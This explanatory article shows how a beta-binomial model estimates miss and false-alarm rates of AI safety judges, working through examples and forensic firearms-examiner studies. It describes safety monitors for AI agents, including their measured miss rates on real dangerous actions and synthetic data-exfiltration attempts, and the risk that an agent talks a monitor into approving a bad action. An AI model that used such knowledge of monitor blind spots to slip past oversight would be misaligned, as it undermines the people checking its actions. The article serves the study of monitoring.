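# Beta-binomial estimation of how often AI safety judges miss violations

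## What does it mean for a safety judge to miss a violation, and why can one rate mislead?

A safety judge is an AI system that decides whether a piece of text or an action breaks a safety rule. Developers of AI models need such judges because people can read only a small fraction of what the models produce. Judges make two kinds of mistake: they pass some violations as acceptable, and they flag some acceptable material as a violation. Missed violations are harder to count because violations are rare, a missed one goes unnoticed, and the share missed changes with the judge's prompt, its model version and the company that runs it. Forensic scientists use the beta-binomial model for examiners who differ in skill. It estimates an error rate from several evaluators, which can be human examiners or AI judges, without assuming that all of them err equally often.

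Some judges are classifiers that screen the messages between users and a model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a screen with two tiers. A fast classifier first checks whether a message touches on biological, chemical or cybersecurity risks. Only flagged messages go to a second model, which reasons about the content and blocks high-risk responses, so a violation that the classifier misses never reaches the second model.

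Graders score a model's responses in a test. People used to do this by hand, but according to *LLM judges on trial*, a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute, human grading is too slow and expensive for the number of tests that developers now run. The institute also lists known biases of graders built on large language models (LLMs), which tend to favour longer outputs, outputs in a particular style, and outputs from models of their own family. These errors depend on the item, meaning the case being judged, and are not random noise.

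Monitors read the actions of an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by running commands and using other software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for the company's coding agent. The monitor sees the user's messages and the command the agent is about to run, then allows or blocks it. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the monitor into a bad decision. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI now runs monitors on all the work that one of its models does with tools outside the company.

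### Truth against verdict

For all of these judges, each item either is a violation or is not, and the judge either flags it or passes it, which makes four possible outcomes. The counts below come from *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests. Human annotators labelled 500 responses without seeing an LLM judge's labels for them.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
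|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 183 | 3 | 186 |
| Acceptable | 43 | 271 | 314 |
| Total | 226 | 274 | 500 |

Four quantities follow from the table:

- The miss rate is the share of true violations that the judge passes: 3/186, or 1.6%.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that the judge flags: 43/314, or 13.7%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are violations: 183/226, or 81%.
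- Prevalence is the share of all items that are violations: 186/500, or 37%.

Human labels are a proxy for the truth here, and people disagree too. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 responses and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The denominator of the miss rate is easy to get wrong. *SARSteer* gives its false-negative rate as 3/500, or 0.6%, which divides the misses by all the items, including 314 that were not violations. Adding another 500 harmless responses to the sample would have halved the figure without making the judge any better at spotting violations.

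The same error has a larger effect in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*. Its automated judge disagreed with the experts on 36 of the 270 responses, with 26 misses and 10 false alarms. The paper divides both counts by all 270 responses, which gives a false-negative rate of 9.6% and a false-positive rate of 3.7%. The judge's precision of 94.4% implies about 169 correct flags, so the sample held roughly 195 true violations and 75 acceptable responses. Dividing the misses by the violations and the false alarms by the acceptable responses gives about 13% for each rate. That false-alarm rate does not fit the paper's comment that the judge is rarely too strict.

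A miss rate is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate, because a judge can always miss less by flagging more. Anthropic published both rates for its two-stage monitor, with and without the second stage. The fast first stage alone missed 6.6% of real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second stage to review the actions the first had flagged cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

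Here, as in Anthropic's account, "positive" means "violation". A miss is a false negative, a false alarm is a false positive, and recall, which many developers report, is one minus the miss rate. Other fields define "positive" differently, so anyone using a rate from another field has to check the definition first. Jailbreak papers, which study prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help, often take a successful attack as the positive. A harmful request that the model refuses is then a negative, although the same request is a positive for a filter that screens incoming requests. In forensic papers the positive is usually "same source", so a false positive in a firearms study is a bullet that an examiner ties to the wrong gun, and a false negative is a true match that the examiner rules out.

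### Rare violations leave few data

Violations make up a far larger share of test sets than of real traffic. In the benchmark *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), between 11% and 28% of the responses from four models were unsafe. For ordinary use of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in 100,000 conversation turns would violate its harassment policy.

Prevalence this low makes precision very low, even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Suppose a judge with the two error rates from the table above screened 100,000 such turns. It would catch eight or nine violations and raise about 13,700 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. Overall accuracy misleads in the opposite direction, because a judge that passed every turn would be right on more than 99.99% of them despite a miss rate of 100%.

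Agreement rates between judges can be similarly misleading. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six judges whether English responses to questions on topics such as regulated advice were safe. The verdicts matched about 74% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was −0.04, no better than chance. When nearly every label is "safe", judges often agree even if they disagree on the difficult cases.

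Low prevalence makes the miss rate hard to estimate because there are few true violations to test the judge on. At 8.6 per 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 turns contains fewer than one violation on average, and finding 50 would mean labelling about 580,000 turns. Even the 8.6 is a count of verdicts by an automated grader. OpenAI obtains such forecasts by replaying past conversations with the new model and having graders label its responses. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues caution in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that the graders may be imperfect. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) adds that the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

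Anthropic had the same shortage, with 10,000 ordinary tool calls for measuring false alarms but only 52 real dangerous actions for measuring misses. To collect each dangerous action, an agent had to attempt it in a real session and someone had to capture and label it. The 17% miss rate therefore represents about nine actions. If the 52 were independent draws, a 95% interval for the miss rate would be roughly 9% to 30%. The matching interval for the false-alarm rate is about 0.3% to 0.5%.

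### One rate for two judges

Adding several judges' results together would help make up for the small number of violations per judge. To check whether this is sound, we can compare the judges' counts with what we would expect if they all had the same miss rate.

Suppose a judge reads n true violations and misses each with the same probability p, independently of the others. The number of misses, x, then follows a binomial distribution:

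P(x) = [n! / (x!(n − x)!)] · pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

The number of misses has mean np and standard deviation √(np(1 − p)). With n = 50 violations and a miss probability of p = 0.2, the mean is 10 misses and the standard deviation is about 3.

Suppose two judges, A and B, each review 50 true violations, and A misses none while B misses 20. The pooled rate divides all misses by all trials, as if both judges had the same error probability. Here it is 20/100, or 20%, which describes neither of them. If both judges did have a 20% miss rate, the probability of A missing none would be about 1 in 70,000, and the probability of B missing at least 20 would be less than 1 in 1,000.

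The usual 95% interval around the pooled rate runs from about 13% to 29%. It contains neither A's observed 0% nor B's 40%. More data of the same kind would make matters worse: with 5,000 violations per judge and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to between 19% and 21%, a very precise statement about a judge that does not exist. An operator who ran only B and trusted the 20% would expect half the misses that actually occur. (A is not necessarily perfect, either. A judge with a true miss rate of 6% would get through 50 violations without a miss roughly one time in twenty.)

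The pooled rate is correct only for an operator that sends half of its violations to A and half to B, in which case about one in five will get through. If B had read 500 violations and missed 200, while A still read 50 and missed none, the pooled rate would be 36%, even though neither judge had changed.

Real judges can differ even more than A and B do. In *AICompanionBench* (2026), a test on conversations between people and AI companions, the false-alarm rates of 20 judge models ranged from 3% to 90%.

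Sometimes it is impossible to tell from the data whether evaluators differ at all. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each encountered one planted dangerous command while working with the coding agent. Only 143 stopped it, a pooled miss rate of 86%. Because each tester gave only one verdict, this result is equally consistent with every tester having a 14% chance of stopping the command and with one in seven always stopping it while the rest never do. Distinguishing between these possibilities would require several planted commands per tester.

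The beta-binomial model gives each judge its own miss rate instead of pooling all the judges into one, and it uses a beta distribution to describe how the rates vary across judges. When a judge has little data, its estimate also draws on data from the others, which statisticians call partial pooling. This makes sense only if the judges, and the items they evaluate, are comparable.

### Exchangeable judges and exchangeable items

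Units are exchangeable if relabelling or reordering them would not change what one expects of them.

Judges A and B are exchangeable to someone who hasn't seen their results and knows only their letters, because swapping the letters would not change what that person expects of either judge. One might still miss 0 violations and the other 20, as long as nobody can say in advance which will be better. The assumption fails once somebody knows that B runs on an older model. It also fails if three judges out of ten are the same model with slightly reworded prompts, because one would expect those three to make similar mistakes.

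One evaluator's verdicts on a series of violations are exchangeable if reordering the items would not change what we expect each verdict to be. In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic found that they blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. A human reviewer's first and sixtieth verdicts are therefore not exchangeable. The automated monitor's block rate stayed flat over the session, so its verdicts pass this particular check.

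Anthropic tested its monitor on 52 real dangerous actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to smuggle data out. It missed 17% of the real actions and 5.7% of the synthetic attempts, so we should expect different miss rates for items from the two sets. Merging the sets would give a miss rate of about 6%, determined almost entirely by the synthetic items.

Where exchangeability does hold, it is very useful. The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti proved that if yes-or-no outcomes are exchangeable, in a sequence that could go on indefinitely, one can treat them as if they arose in two steps. First comes an unknown rate p, drawn from some distribution F. Then each outcome occurs independently with probability p. The probability of any particular sequence with x misses in n items is

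∫ pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ dF(p)

The outcomes are independent only given the miss rate p. To someone who doesn't know p, ten misses in a row make an eleventh look more likely, because they suggest that p is high. The same reasoning applies to the judges themselves. If they are exchangeable and we can imagine an endless supply of them, we can treat their miss rates as independent draws from a common distribution. De Finetti's theorem doesn't specify the shape of that distribution.

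## How does a beta-binomial model pool error rates that are not equal?

De Finetti's theorem does not specify how miss rates vary from judge to judge. The beta-binomial model adds the assumption that they follow a beta distribution, one of a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1.

Suppose a company has eight judge configurations, each a different combination of model version, prompt, threshold and operator's policy. Each is tested on its own random sample of 50 true violations, and the numbers missed are 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 9 and 20. Together the configurations miss 40 of 400, so the pooled rate is 10%, with a usual 95% interval of about 7.1% to 12.9%. Only one of the eight observed miss rates (4/50, or 8%) lies inside that interval. If every configuration really missed 10% of violations, the chance of a given configuration missing 20 or more out of 50 would be about 1 in 40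 million.

### The model in two steps

1. Configuration j has its own miss probability, p_j, which comes from a beta distribution: p_j ~ Beta(μs, (1 − μ)s).
2. Given p_j, the number of misses x_j among n_j violations is binomial: x_j ~ Binomial(n_j, p_j).

The mean rate μ is the average miss probability over all the configurations that the eight represent. The concentration s measures how tightly the configurations' miss probabilities cluster around μ. Most textbooks use the parameters α and β instead, where α = μs and β = (1 − μ)s. The same model works for false alarms if n_j is the number of acceptable items and x_j is the number of those that the configuration flags.

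For the eight configurations, a simple fit gives μ = 0.10 and s ≈ 4.5, so α ≈ 0.45 and β ≈ 4.05. Under this very lopsided distribution, half of all configurations would have a miss rate below 5%, and about one in six would have a rate above 20%. The standard deviation of the rates is about 13 percentage points. By contrast, *Overdispersed and Markovian Children* (2026) fits the model to the number of girls in each of many families and gets α ≈ 41 and β ≈ 44, so s ≈ 85. The chance of a girl then varies between families with a standard deviation of only 5 percentage points around a mean of 48%.

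Nobody observes p_j directly, so to get the probability of a count we have to average the binomial formula over every value that p_j could take. Leaving out the subscripts:

P(x) = ∫ [n! / (x!(n − x)!)] pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ · pᵅ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵝ⁻¹ / B(α, β) dp

Here B(a, b) = Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b), and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The powers of p and of 1 − p combine, so the integral has an exact answer:

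P(x) = [n! / (x!(n − x)!)] · B(x + α, n − x + β) / B(α, β)

This is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observed count with the unknown p_j averaged out. With the fitted values, a configuration has about a 30% chance of missing none of 50 violations and about a 5% chance of missing 20 or more. Under a binomial model with a 10% miss rate, the chance of zero misses is only 1 in 200. Both the best and the worst of the eight results are therefore plausible under the beta-binomial model.

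### How much extra variation the model allows

The number of misses varies for two reasons: luck in which violations a configuration happens to miss, and differences between configurations. The variance is the sum of the two:

Var(x) = E[np(1 − p)] + Var(np)

The variance of the beta distribution is μ(1 − μ)/(s + 1). If we write ρ for 1/(s + 1), the first term becomes nμ(1 − μ)(1 − ρ) and the second becomes n²μ(1 − μ)ρ. They add up to

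Var(x) = nμ(1 − μ) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The part before the brackets is the ordinary binomial variance, and the part in brackets is the design effect. *Beta‐binomial model for meta‐analysis of odds ratios* gives the same formula. (The version printed in a widely available tutorial by Young-Xu and Chan (2008), *Pooling overdispersed binomial data to estimate event rate*, has ρ alone in place of the brackets. In this example that would make the variance smaller than the binomial one, which is impossible under the model.)

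The intraclass correlation ρ is the correlation between two verdicts by the same judge configuration on different violations. In the example, ρ is about 0.18. A configuration picked at random has a 10% chance of missing the first violation it reads. If it misses that one, its chance of missing the next rises to 26%, because a configuration that missed the first is more likely to be one of the weaker ones.

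When ρ is 0, s is infinite and every configuration has the same miss rate. The design effect is then 1, and the pooled rate and its usual interval are correct. As ρ approaches 1, s approaches 0 and the beta distribution concentrates at 0 and 1. In the limit, each configuration misses either every violation or none, so fifty verdicts from one configuration give no more information than one. *Modeling Bounded Count Environmental Data Using a Contaminated Beta-Binomial Regression Model* (2025) describes this limit as a distribution with only two possible values.

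When n = 1, the design effect is 1 for any value of ρ, so whether Anthropic's paid testers differed could not be determined from one verdict per tester.

### Estimating the mean and the concentration

The method of moments chooses μ and s so that the model's mean and variance match those of the data. It takes four lines of arithmetic for the eight configurations:

- The mean of the observed rates is 0.10, and their variance, dividing by seven, is 0.0178.
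- If all the configurations had a 10% miss rate, the variance would be 0.1 × 0.9/50 = 0.0018.
- The design effect is the ratio of the two, about 9.9, so ρ ≈ (9.9 − 1)/49 ≈ 0.18 and s ≈ 1/0.18 − 1 ≈ 4.5.
- The standard error of the mean is √(0.0178/8), or 4.7 percentage points, where the pooled calculation gave 1.5.

The 400 verdicts carry about as much information on the mean as 40 independent ones would. A 95% interval for the mean runs from roughly 1% to 19%, and even that is a crude estimate because there are only eight configurations. Labelling more violations for the same eight configurations would barely narrow the interval, since the standard error would never fall below 4.5 points.

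When there are only a few groups, small choices in the calculation affect the estimate of ρ. Young-Xu and Chan's formula for equal-sized groups divides by eight where the calculation here divides by seven, and gives a ρ of 0.16.

When the configurations have read different numbers of violations, the model also changes the weight each one gets in the mean. The pooled rate weights each configuration by n, the number of violations it read. The moment method that Young-Xu and Chan describe, which dates to the statistician Joel Kleinman in 1973, weights it by n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ). Because ρ is unknown, one starts with a guess, estimates μ and ρ, recalculates the weights and repeats until the estimates stop changing. If judge A missed none of 50 violations and judge B missed 200 of 500, their pooled rate is 36%. With ρ = 0.18, their weights are nearly equal and the estimated mean is 21%.

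Young-Xu and Chan show the effect in real data. They combined 41 groups of patients taking the antifungal drug terbinafine to estimate the share who stop treatment because of side effects. Nobody stopped for that reason in 16 of the groups. The pooled rate was 3.70% with a standard error of 0.34 percentage points, while the beta-binomial estimate was 3.44% with a standard error of 0.59 points.

These estimates come from maximum likelihood, the more common method. It finds the μ and s that maximize the product of the marginal likelihoods of all the observed counts. No formula gives these values directly, so a computer has to search for them. For the eight configurations, the search gives μ ≈ 10.2% and s ≈ 7.2, which makes ρ about 0.12. The standard error of the mean is 4.0 percentage points.

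The two methods agree on the mean but not on the concentration. The method of moments uses squared deviations, and 72% of their total comes from the one configuration that missed 20. Maximum likelihood gives that configuration less influence. Neither estimate of s is very reliable, as the standard error under maximum likelihood is about 4.7. Eight configurations are enough to show that miss rates differ but not to estimate precisely by how much.

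In empirical Bayes, the analyst estimates μ and s from the data, then treats them as known when estimating each configuration's rate. This is simple, but it makes the results look more certain than they are. A full Bayesian analysis gives μ and s prior distributions and averages over the values that are plausible given the data. A case study for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, uses a flat prior for the mean and a prior for the concentration that favours smaller values. With few groups, the prior for s can noticeably affect the answer.

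The full Bayesian version did well in simulations by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They generated test results for clusters of questions, such as several questions about one passage, so each group was a set of questions rather than a judge. They then counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. In small samples, standard intervals contained it too rarely, even with a correction for clustering. Only the beta-binomial intervals had the right coverage at every sample size, partly because the simulated data came from the same model and priors as the analysis. The simulations therefore show that the intervals work if the assumptions hold, but not whether real judges satisfy those assumptions.

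### What happens to each configuration's estimate

Once μ and s are known, the estimate for a single configuration is easy to calculate. Its miss probability, given its own data, again follows a beta distribution, with x_j added to α and the number of catches added to β. The mean of that distribution is

(x_j + μs) / (n_j + s)

It is as if the configuration had read s extra violations and missed a share μ of them. The same formula can be written as a weighted average:

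[n_j/(n_j + s)] · (x_j/n_j) + [s/(n_j + s)] · μ

With 50 violations and s = 4.5, a configuration's own observed rate gets 92% of the weight and the group mean gets 8%. With five violations, the weights are 53% and 47%. When s is very large, every configuration gets the group mean (full pooling), and when s is close to 0, each one keeps its own observed rate (almost no pooling).

The table shows the method-of-moments estimates. It also includes a ninth configuration, which has read only five violations so far and was not used to estimate μ and s.

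| Misses | Observed miss rate | Partially pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 0.8% |
| 1 of 50 (two configurations) | 2% | 2.7% |
| 2 of 50 | 4% | 4.5% |
| 3 of 50 | 6% | 6.3% |
| 4 of 50 | 8% | 8.2% |
| 9 of 50 | 18% | 17.3% |
| 20 of 50 | 40% | 37.5% |
| 0 of 5 (ninth configuration) | 0% | 4.7% |

Pooling barely changes the first eight estimates, because the configurations differ so much that 50 violations from one outweigh the information from the others. It changes the ninth much more, because five catches in a row are weak evidence. A configuration that misses 10% of violations would catch five in a row 59% of the time. The ninth estimate also depends most on s, and would be 6.0% instead of 4.7% with the maximum-likelihood values.

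Pulling estimates towards the group mean usually makes predictions better, though it may seem unfair to a configuration with a perfect record. It helps because the best and worst early records are partly luck, as a well-known set of baseball data in the Stan case study shows. The data set lists the hits of 18 players in their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season and in the rest of that season. Roberto Clemente began with the highest average, 40%, and then hit 35%. Max Alvis began with the lowest, 16%, and then hit 20%. All eight players who began above the group's average did worse afterwards, and nine of the ten who began below it did better.

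*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies the same idea to LLM judges. The groups are scoring rubrics, and the model corrects a judge's numerical scores to bring them closer to human scores. Five reference points are too few to correct a rubric separately, so the model also uses data from the other rubrics. It uses normal distributions instead of betas because it models scores, not counts of errors.

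The configuration with no misses in 50 verdicts shows how much the estimates depend on exchangeability. The model puts 95% of the probability on this configuration's miss rate being below 3.3%, while the corresponding upper limit from its own 50 verdicts alone would be 5.8%. The difference comes entirely from the other seven configurations, most of which also did well. An operator with reason to think this configuration is weaker than the rest would not be justified in using the lower figure.

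### Three different questions about a miss rate

"What is the miss rate?" can mean three things, and the answers in this example are far apart.

The mean miss rate over all configurations, μ, is about 10%, with a rough interval of 1% to 19%. It is the relevant number for someone who wants to know how well a whole class of judges performs. It counts every configuration equally, however much each one is used. If one configuration handles nine-tenths of a company's traffic, the share of violations that get through will be close to that configuration's rate and may be far from μ.

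An operator needs the miss rate of the configuration it runs. For the configuration that missed 20 of 50, the estimate is 37.5%, with a 95% interval from roughly 25% to 50%. This interval does not overlap the interval for the mean, but the two are consistent because the mean can be low even when one configuration has a high miss rate.

A company that is about to change its prompt or model version has no data on the new configuration. Its best single guess for the miss rate is still 10%, but the uncertainty is the full spread of the beta distribution. Under the fitted beta, a new configuration has about a 17% chance of missing more than a fifth of violations, and the middle 95% of the distribution runs from almost 0% to about 46%. Testing more configurations would shrink the interval for the mean towards zero width, but it would not do the same to this range, because the true miss rates differ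 between configurations.

Chumbley, Morris and colleagues (2021) warn against one of these confusions in *Accuracy, Repeatability, and Reproducibility of Firearm Comparisons Part 1*. They used the beta-binomial model for firearms examiners, and they point out that their intervals are for the mean error rate and do not bound the error rate of any one examiner. But they also describe the intervals as covering "the overall error rate that would be expected for a randomly selected examiner". This wording could lead a reader to make a different mistake and think that a new examiner's error rate will probably lie inside the interval. The phrase refers to the mean, which is the share of errors in a large number of comparisons, each by a different examiner chosen at random.

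Toxicologists have long worked on the question about a new group, because they check whether the number of tumours in an animal study's untreated group is in line with earlier studies. Menssen and Rathjens (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Overdispersed Binomial Endpoints*, tested several ways of setting the limits for this check. In simulations, the common rules of thumb, such as the range of past results or their mean plus or minus two standard deviations, all failed to give the intended error rate, partly because these distributions are often lopsided. For the eight judge configurations, the two-standard-deviation rule predicts that a new configuration reading 50 violations will miss between −8 and 18 of them. The fitted beta-binomial distribution gives 0 to 24.

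Even 0 to 24 is too narrow, because calculating it assumes that μ and s are known exactly. Menssen and Rathjens got the best results by simulating many new data sets from the fitted model and re-estimating the parameters each time. They then widened the limits until they covered the intended share of new results. A full Bayesian analysis also accounts for uncertainty in μ and s. It draws them from their joint distribution, then draws a new miss probability, then a new count.

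### Misses and false alarms together

Researchers usually fit misses and false alarms separately, with one beta distribution for each. Chumbley and colleagues did this for the two kinds of examiner error. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, did something similar outside safety, for automated judges that decide whether answers to factual questions are correct. Their model gives each judge one parameter for how often it recognises correct answers and another for how often it recognises wrong ones.

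Separate fits give valid estimates of each mean, but they don't show whether the configurations that miss few violations also raise few false alarms. There is good reason to expect that they don't, because a stricter configuration misses less but raises more false alarms, as seen in the two versions of Anthropic's monitor.

Suppose that false-alarm rates in the example had the same beta distribution as miss rates. About 51% of configurations would then be below 5% on each rate. If the two rates were unrelated, about 26% of configurations would be below 5% on both. If the configurations with the lowest miss rates always had the highest false-alarm rates, only about 2% would be. The two separate fits would be identical in both cases, so a company looking for a judge with few errors of either kind could not tell from the fits whether such judges are common or rare.

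To include the trade-off between the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, a model can replace the two betas with a joint normal distribution for the log-odds of the two rates, which has a separate parameter for their correlation. This model needs more configurations, because a correlation is hard to estimate from eight points. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton, 2024) suggests a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta to more than two categories, for tables of true and false positives and negatives. That models all four outcomes at once but leaves out the trade-off, because the resulting miss rate and false-alarm rate are independent of each other.

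Counting who makes each kind of error is a useful first check for a trade-off between the two. Of the 173 examiners in Chumbley and colleagues' study, 27 wrongly ruled out at least one true match between bullets, 10 declared at least one false match, and three did both. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, we would expect one or two examiners to have made both, so there is no sign of a trade-off here. But the numbers are very small, and examiners could avoid either error by calling a comparison inconclusive, an option many safety judges lack.

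### Where the model came from

J. G. Skellam described the beta-binomial model in 1948 and applied it to counts of chromosome associations in *Brassica*, the genus that includes cabbage and mustard. The counts varied more than a binomial distribution predicts. *Modeling Sums of Exchangeable Binary Variables* (2020) reanalyzes these data and finds that the binomial model fits poorly (p = 0.04) and the beta-binomial fits well (p = 0.86). Two other models for correlated outcomes fit at least as well, so the good fit is evidence that the outcomes were correlated, but not that the underlying probabilities followed a beta distribution.

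Skellam treated the beta distribution as an approximation. As Young-Xu and Chan quote him, one could in most cases "take this form of distribution as a convenient approximation". The convenience is mostly mathematical, since the beta gives the marginal likelihood and the partial-pooling formula simple forms. *A new Bernstein-binomial model for fitting finite discrete data with over-dispersion* (2026) objects that choosing the beta for this reason is arbitrary, and proposes a more flexible family that can approximate any continuous distribution of rates. Chumbley and colleagues admit that they have no formal evidence for the beta. They argue that nobody can observe an examiner's true error rate and that each examiner provides little data, so it would be hard to make a case for anything better. With eight judge configurations, their argument is stronger, because data that can hardly determine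 s cannot determine the shape of a more complicated curve either. The objection that the beta is arbitrary would be stronger with several hundred configurations.

Other fields adopted the model for outcomes that come in groups. According to *Beta-binomial/gamma-Poisson regression models for repeated counts with random parameters* (2010), Williams used it in 1975 to compare fetal abnormalities in the litters of rats on a chemical diet with those in a control group. Outcomes within a litter tend to be similar, as do verdicts from the same judge.

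The beta-binomial model came to be used for error rates through biometrics, the automatic recognition of people by features such as fingerprints. In *Measuring Verification Device Error Rates* (1987), Watson, Johnstone and Driscoll observed that a device makes more mistakes with some people than with others, so its pooled error rate is only the average of a distribution. They thought the average was enough for most security systems. Schuckers later used the beta-binomial distribution to assess such devices. In *Approximate Confidence Intervals for Estimation of Matching Error Rates* (2004), Atkinson and Schuckers simulated beta-binomial data to check whether their intervals for a device's error rate were wide enough when attempts by the same person are correlated.

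In Schuckers's model, the group is the person whose identity the device checks, so it is closer to an item than to a judge. *An Update on a World Wide Study of Bullets* (Hamby, Warren and colleagues, 2024) uses the same model, but the group is a firearms examiner, who had to match 15 bullets to the barrels that fired them. The formulas are the same, but ρ now measures how alike one examiner's verdicts are, and the beta distribution describes differences in skill between examiners.

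## What did the model show about forensic examiners?

Firearms examiners compare the microscopic marks on fired bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether the same gun fired them. To find out how often examiners are wrong, Chumbley and colleagues tested 173 volunteers in a study run by the FBI and the US Department of Energy's Ames Laboratory. The accuracy round had 8,640 comparisons, half of bullets and half of cartridge cases.

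Examiners received packets by post, each with 15 sets of bullets and 15 sets of cartridge cases. A set contained one item of unknown origin and two reference items from a single gun. The study was open-set, meaning that an unknown item might have no match, and only about a third had one. Each set was a separate problem, so examiners could not work out one answer from the others. The study was double-blind. Staff who dealt with the examiners did not know the right answers, and staff who scored the answers did not know who had given them. The researchers chose guns and ammunition that make comparison difficult and asked examiners not to have colleagues check their conclusions.

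Examiners could declare an identification (same gun), an elimination (different guns), or an inconclusive result. A false elimination corresponds to a safety judge's miss, and a false identification to a false alarm. The counts below leave out 138 comparisons that had no usable verdict.

| | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, same gun | 1,076 | 288 | 41 | 1,405 |
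| Bullets, different guns | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 2,842 |
| Cartridge cases, same gun | 1,056 | 339 | 25 | 1,420 |
| Cartridge cases, different guns | 26 | 1,434 | 1,375 | 2,835 |

### A few examiners made most of the errors

Of the 173 examiners, 139 made no errors on bullets and 137 made none on cartridge cases. Thirteen examiners made 54 of the 112 errors, and the six most error-prone made 33.

Chumbley and colleagues used chi-square tests to check whether all examiners had the same chance of reaching the right conclusion. The tests rejected this hypothesis for matching and non-matching sets of both bullets and cartridge cases (p < 0.001). But errors were too rare to test separately, so the researchers grouped them with inconclusive verdicts. Examiners who differed only in how often they said "inconclusive" could therefore have produced the same result.

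Better evidence that examiners' error rates differ comes from counting how many examiners made each kind of error. Ten examiners made all 20 false identifications of bullets, and five of them made 15 of those errors. If all examiners had been equally likely to make this error, about 19 of them would have made the 20 errors. By contrast, 21 examiners made the false eliminations of cartridge cases, and equal rates would have given about 23. The evidence for unequal rates is therefore much stronger for some kinds of error than for others.

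The next table compares Chumbley and colleagues' published beta-binomial estimates with the pooled rates. The equal-rates intervals come from the exact Clopper–Pearson method, which assumes that every examiner has the same error probability.

| Error | Pooled rate | Equal-rates 95% interval | Beta-binomial mean | Beta-binomial 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False identification, bullets | 0.704% | 0.43% to 1.08% | 0.656% | 0.305% to 1.42% |
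| False elimination, bullets | 2.92% | 2.10% to 3.94% | 2.87% | 1.89% to 4.26% |
| False identification, cartridge cases | 0.917% | 0.60% to 1.34% | 0.933% | 0.548% to 1.57% |
| False elimination, cartridge cases | 1.76% | 1.14% to 2.59% | 1.87% | 1.16% to 2.99% |

The model barely changes the estimates, but it widens their intervals. The interval widens most for false identifications of bullets, where the errors were most concentrated. It is about 1.7 times as wide as the one that assumes equal rates.

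The difference in width also gives a rough idea of how much the examiners vary. It implies a design effect of a little under 3. With about 16 non-matching bullets per examiner, the intraclass correlation ρ between two verdicts by the same examiner is then about 0.11, and the concentration s is about 8. These values reproduce the pattern of errors well:

| False identifications of bullets | Examiners observed | Expected if all rates were equal | Expected under the beta-binomial model |
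|---|---|---|---|
| None | 163 | 154 | 163 |
| One | 5 | 18 | 6 |
| Two or more | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The close fit supports giving each examiner a separate error rate, though any distribution with many careful examiners and a few error-prone ones would fit about as well as the beta.

Under this fit, roughly one examiner in 25 has a false-identification rate above 5%, while most have a rate close to zero. Partial pooling gives an estimate of 0.2% for an examiner who made no false identifications in 20 non-matching comparisons, and about 11% for one who made three. Both estimates fall outside the published interval of 0.305% to 1.42% because that interval is only for the mean rate. Chumbley and colleagues expect most examiners to do better than the published percentages and a few to do worse.

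### The earlier Ames study

An earlier study from Ames Laboratory found the same concentration of errors. In *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons*, Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues (2014) tested 218 examiners. Each received 15 sets of cartridge cases fired by new Ruger pistols. Five sets matched and ten did not.

The examiners made 22 false identifications in 2,178 comparisons, a pooled rate of 1.010%. Five examiners made 20 of the 22, so they misjudged an average of four of their ten non-matching sets each. The beta-binomial model estimated a mean error rate of 0.939%, with a 95% interval of 0.360% to 2.261%. Assuming that all examiners had the same error rate would narrow the interval to about 0.63% to 1.53%.

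Examiners made only four false eliminations in 1,090 comparisons, or 0.367%. For this rate, Baldwin and colleagues used the Clopper–Pearson interval, which ran from 0.10% to 0.94%. They also found that 2.3% of the reference cartridge cases carried marks too poor to use. Since that share is larger than the error rate, some of the four errors may have come from badly marked items rather than poor judgement.

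The false-identification rate for cartridge cases was almost identical in the two studies, at 0.939% and 0.933%. The intervals are wide, so such close agreement is partly luck. The false-elimination rate was five times higher in the later study. Chumbley and colleagues suggest that its steel cartridge cases were harder to compare than the brass ones in the earlier study. An average error rate over examiners also depends on the items they compare.

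### Estimates for individual fingerprint examiners

Neither firearms report gives estimates for individual examiners, but *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies* (Hendricks and Neumann, 2019) does, using data from a fingerprint study that Ulery and colleagues published in 2011. In the 2011 study, 169 examiners each judged about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744, giving 17,121 verdicts in all.

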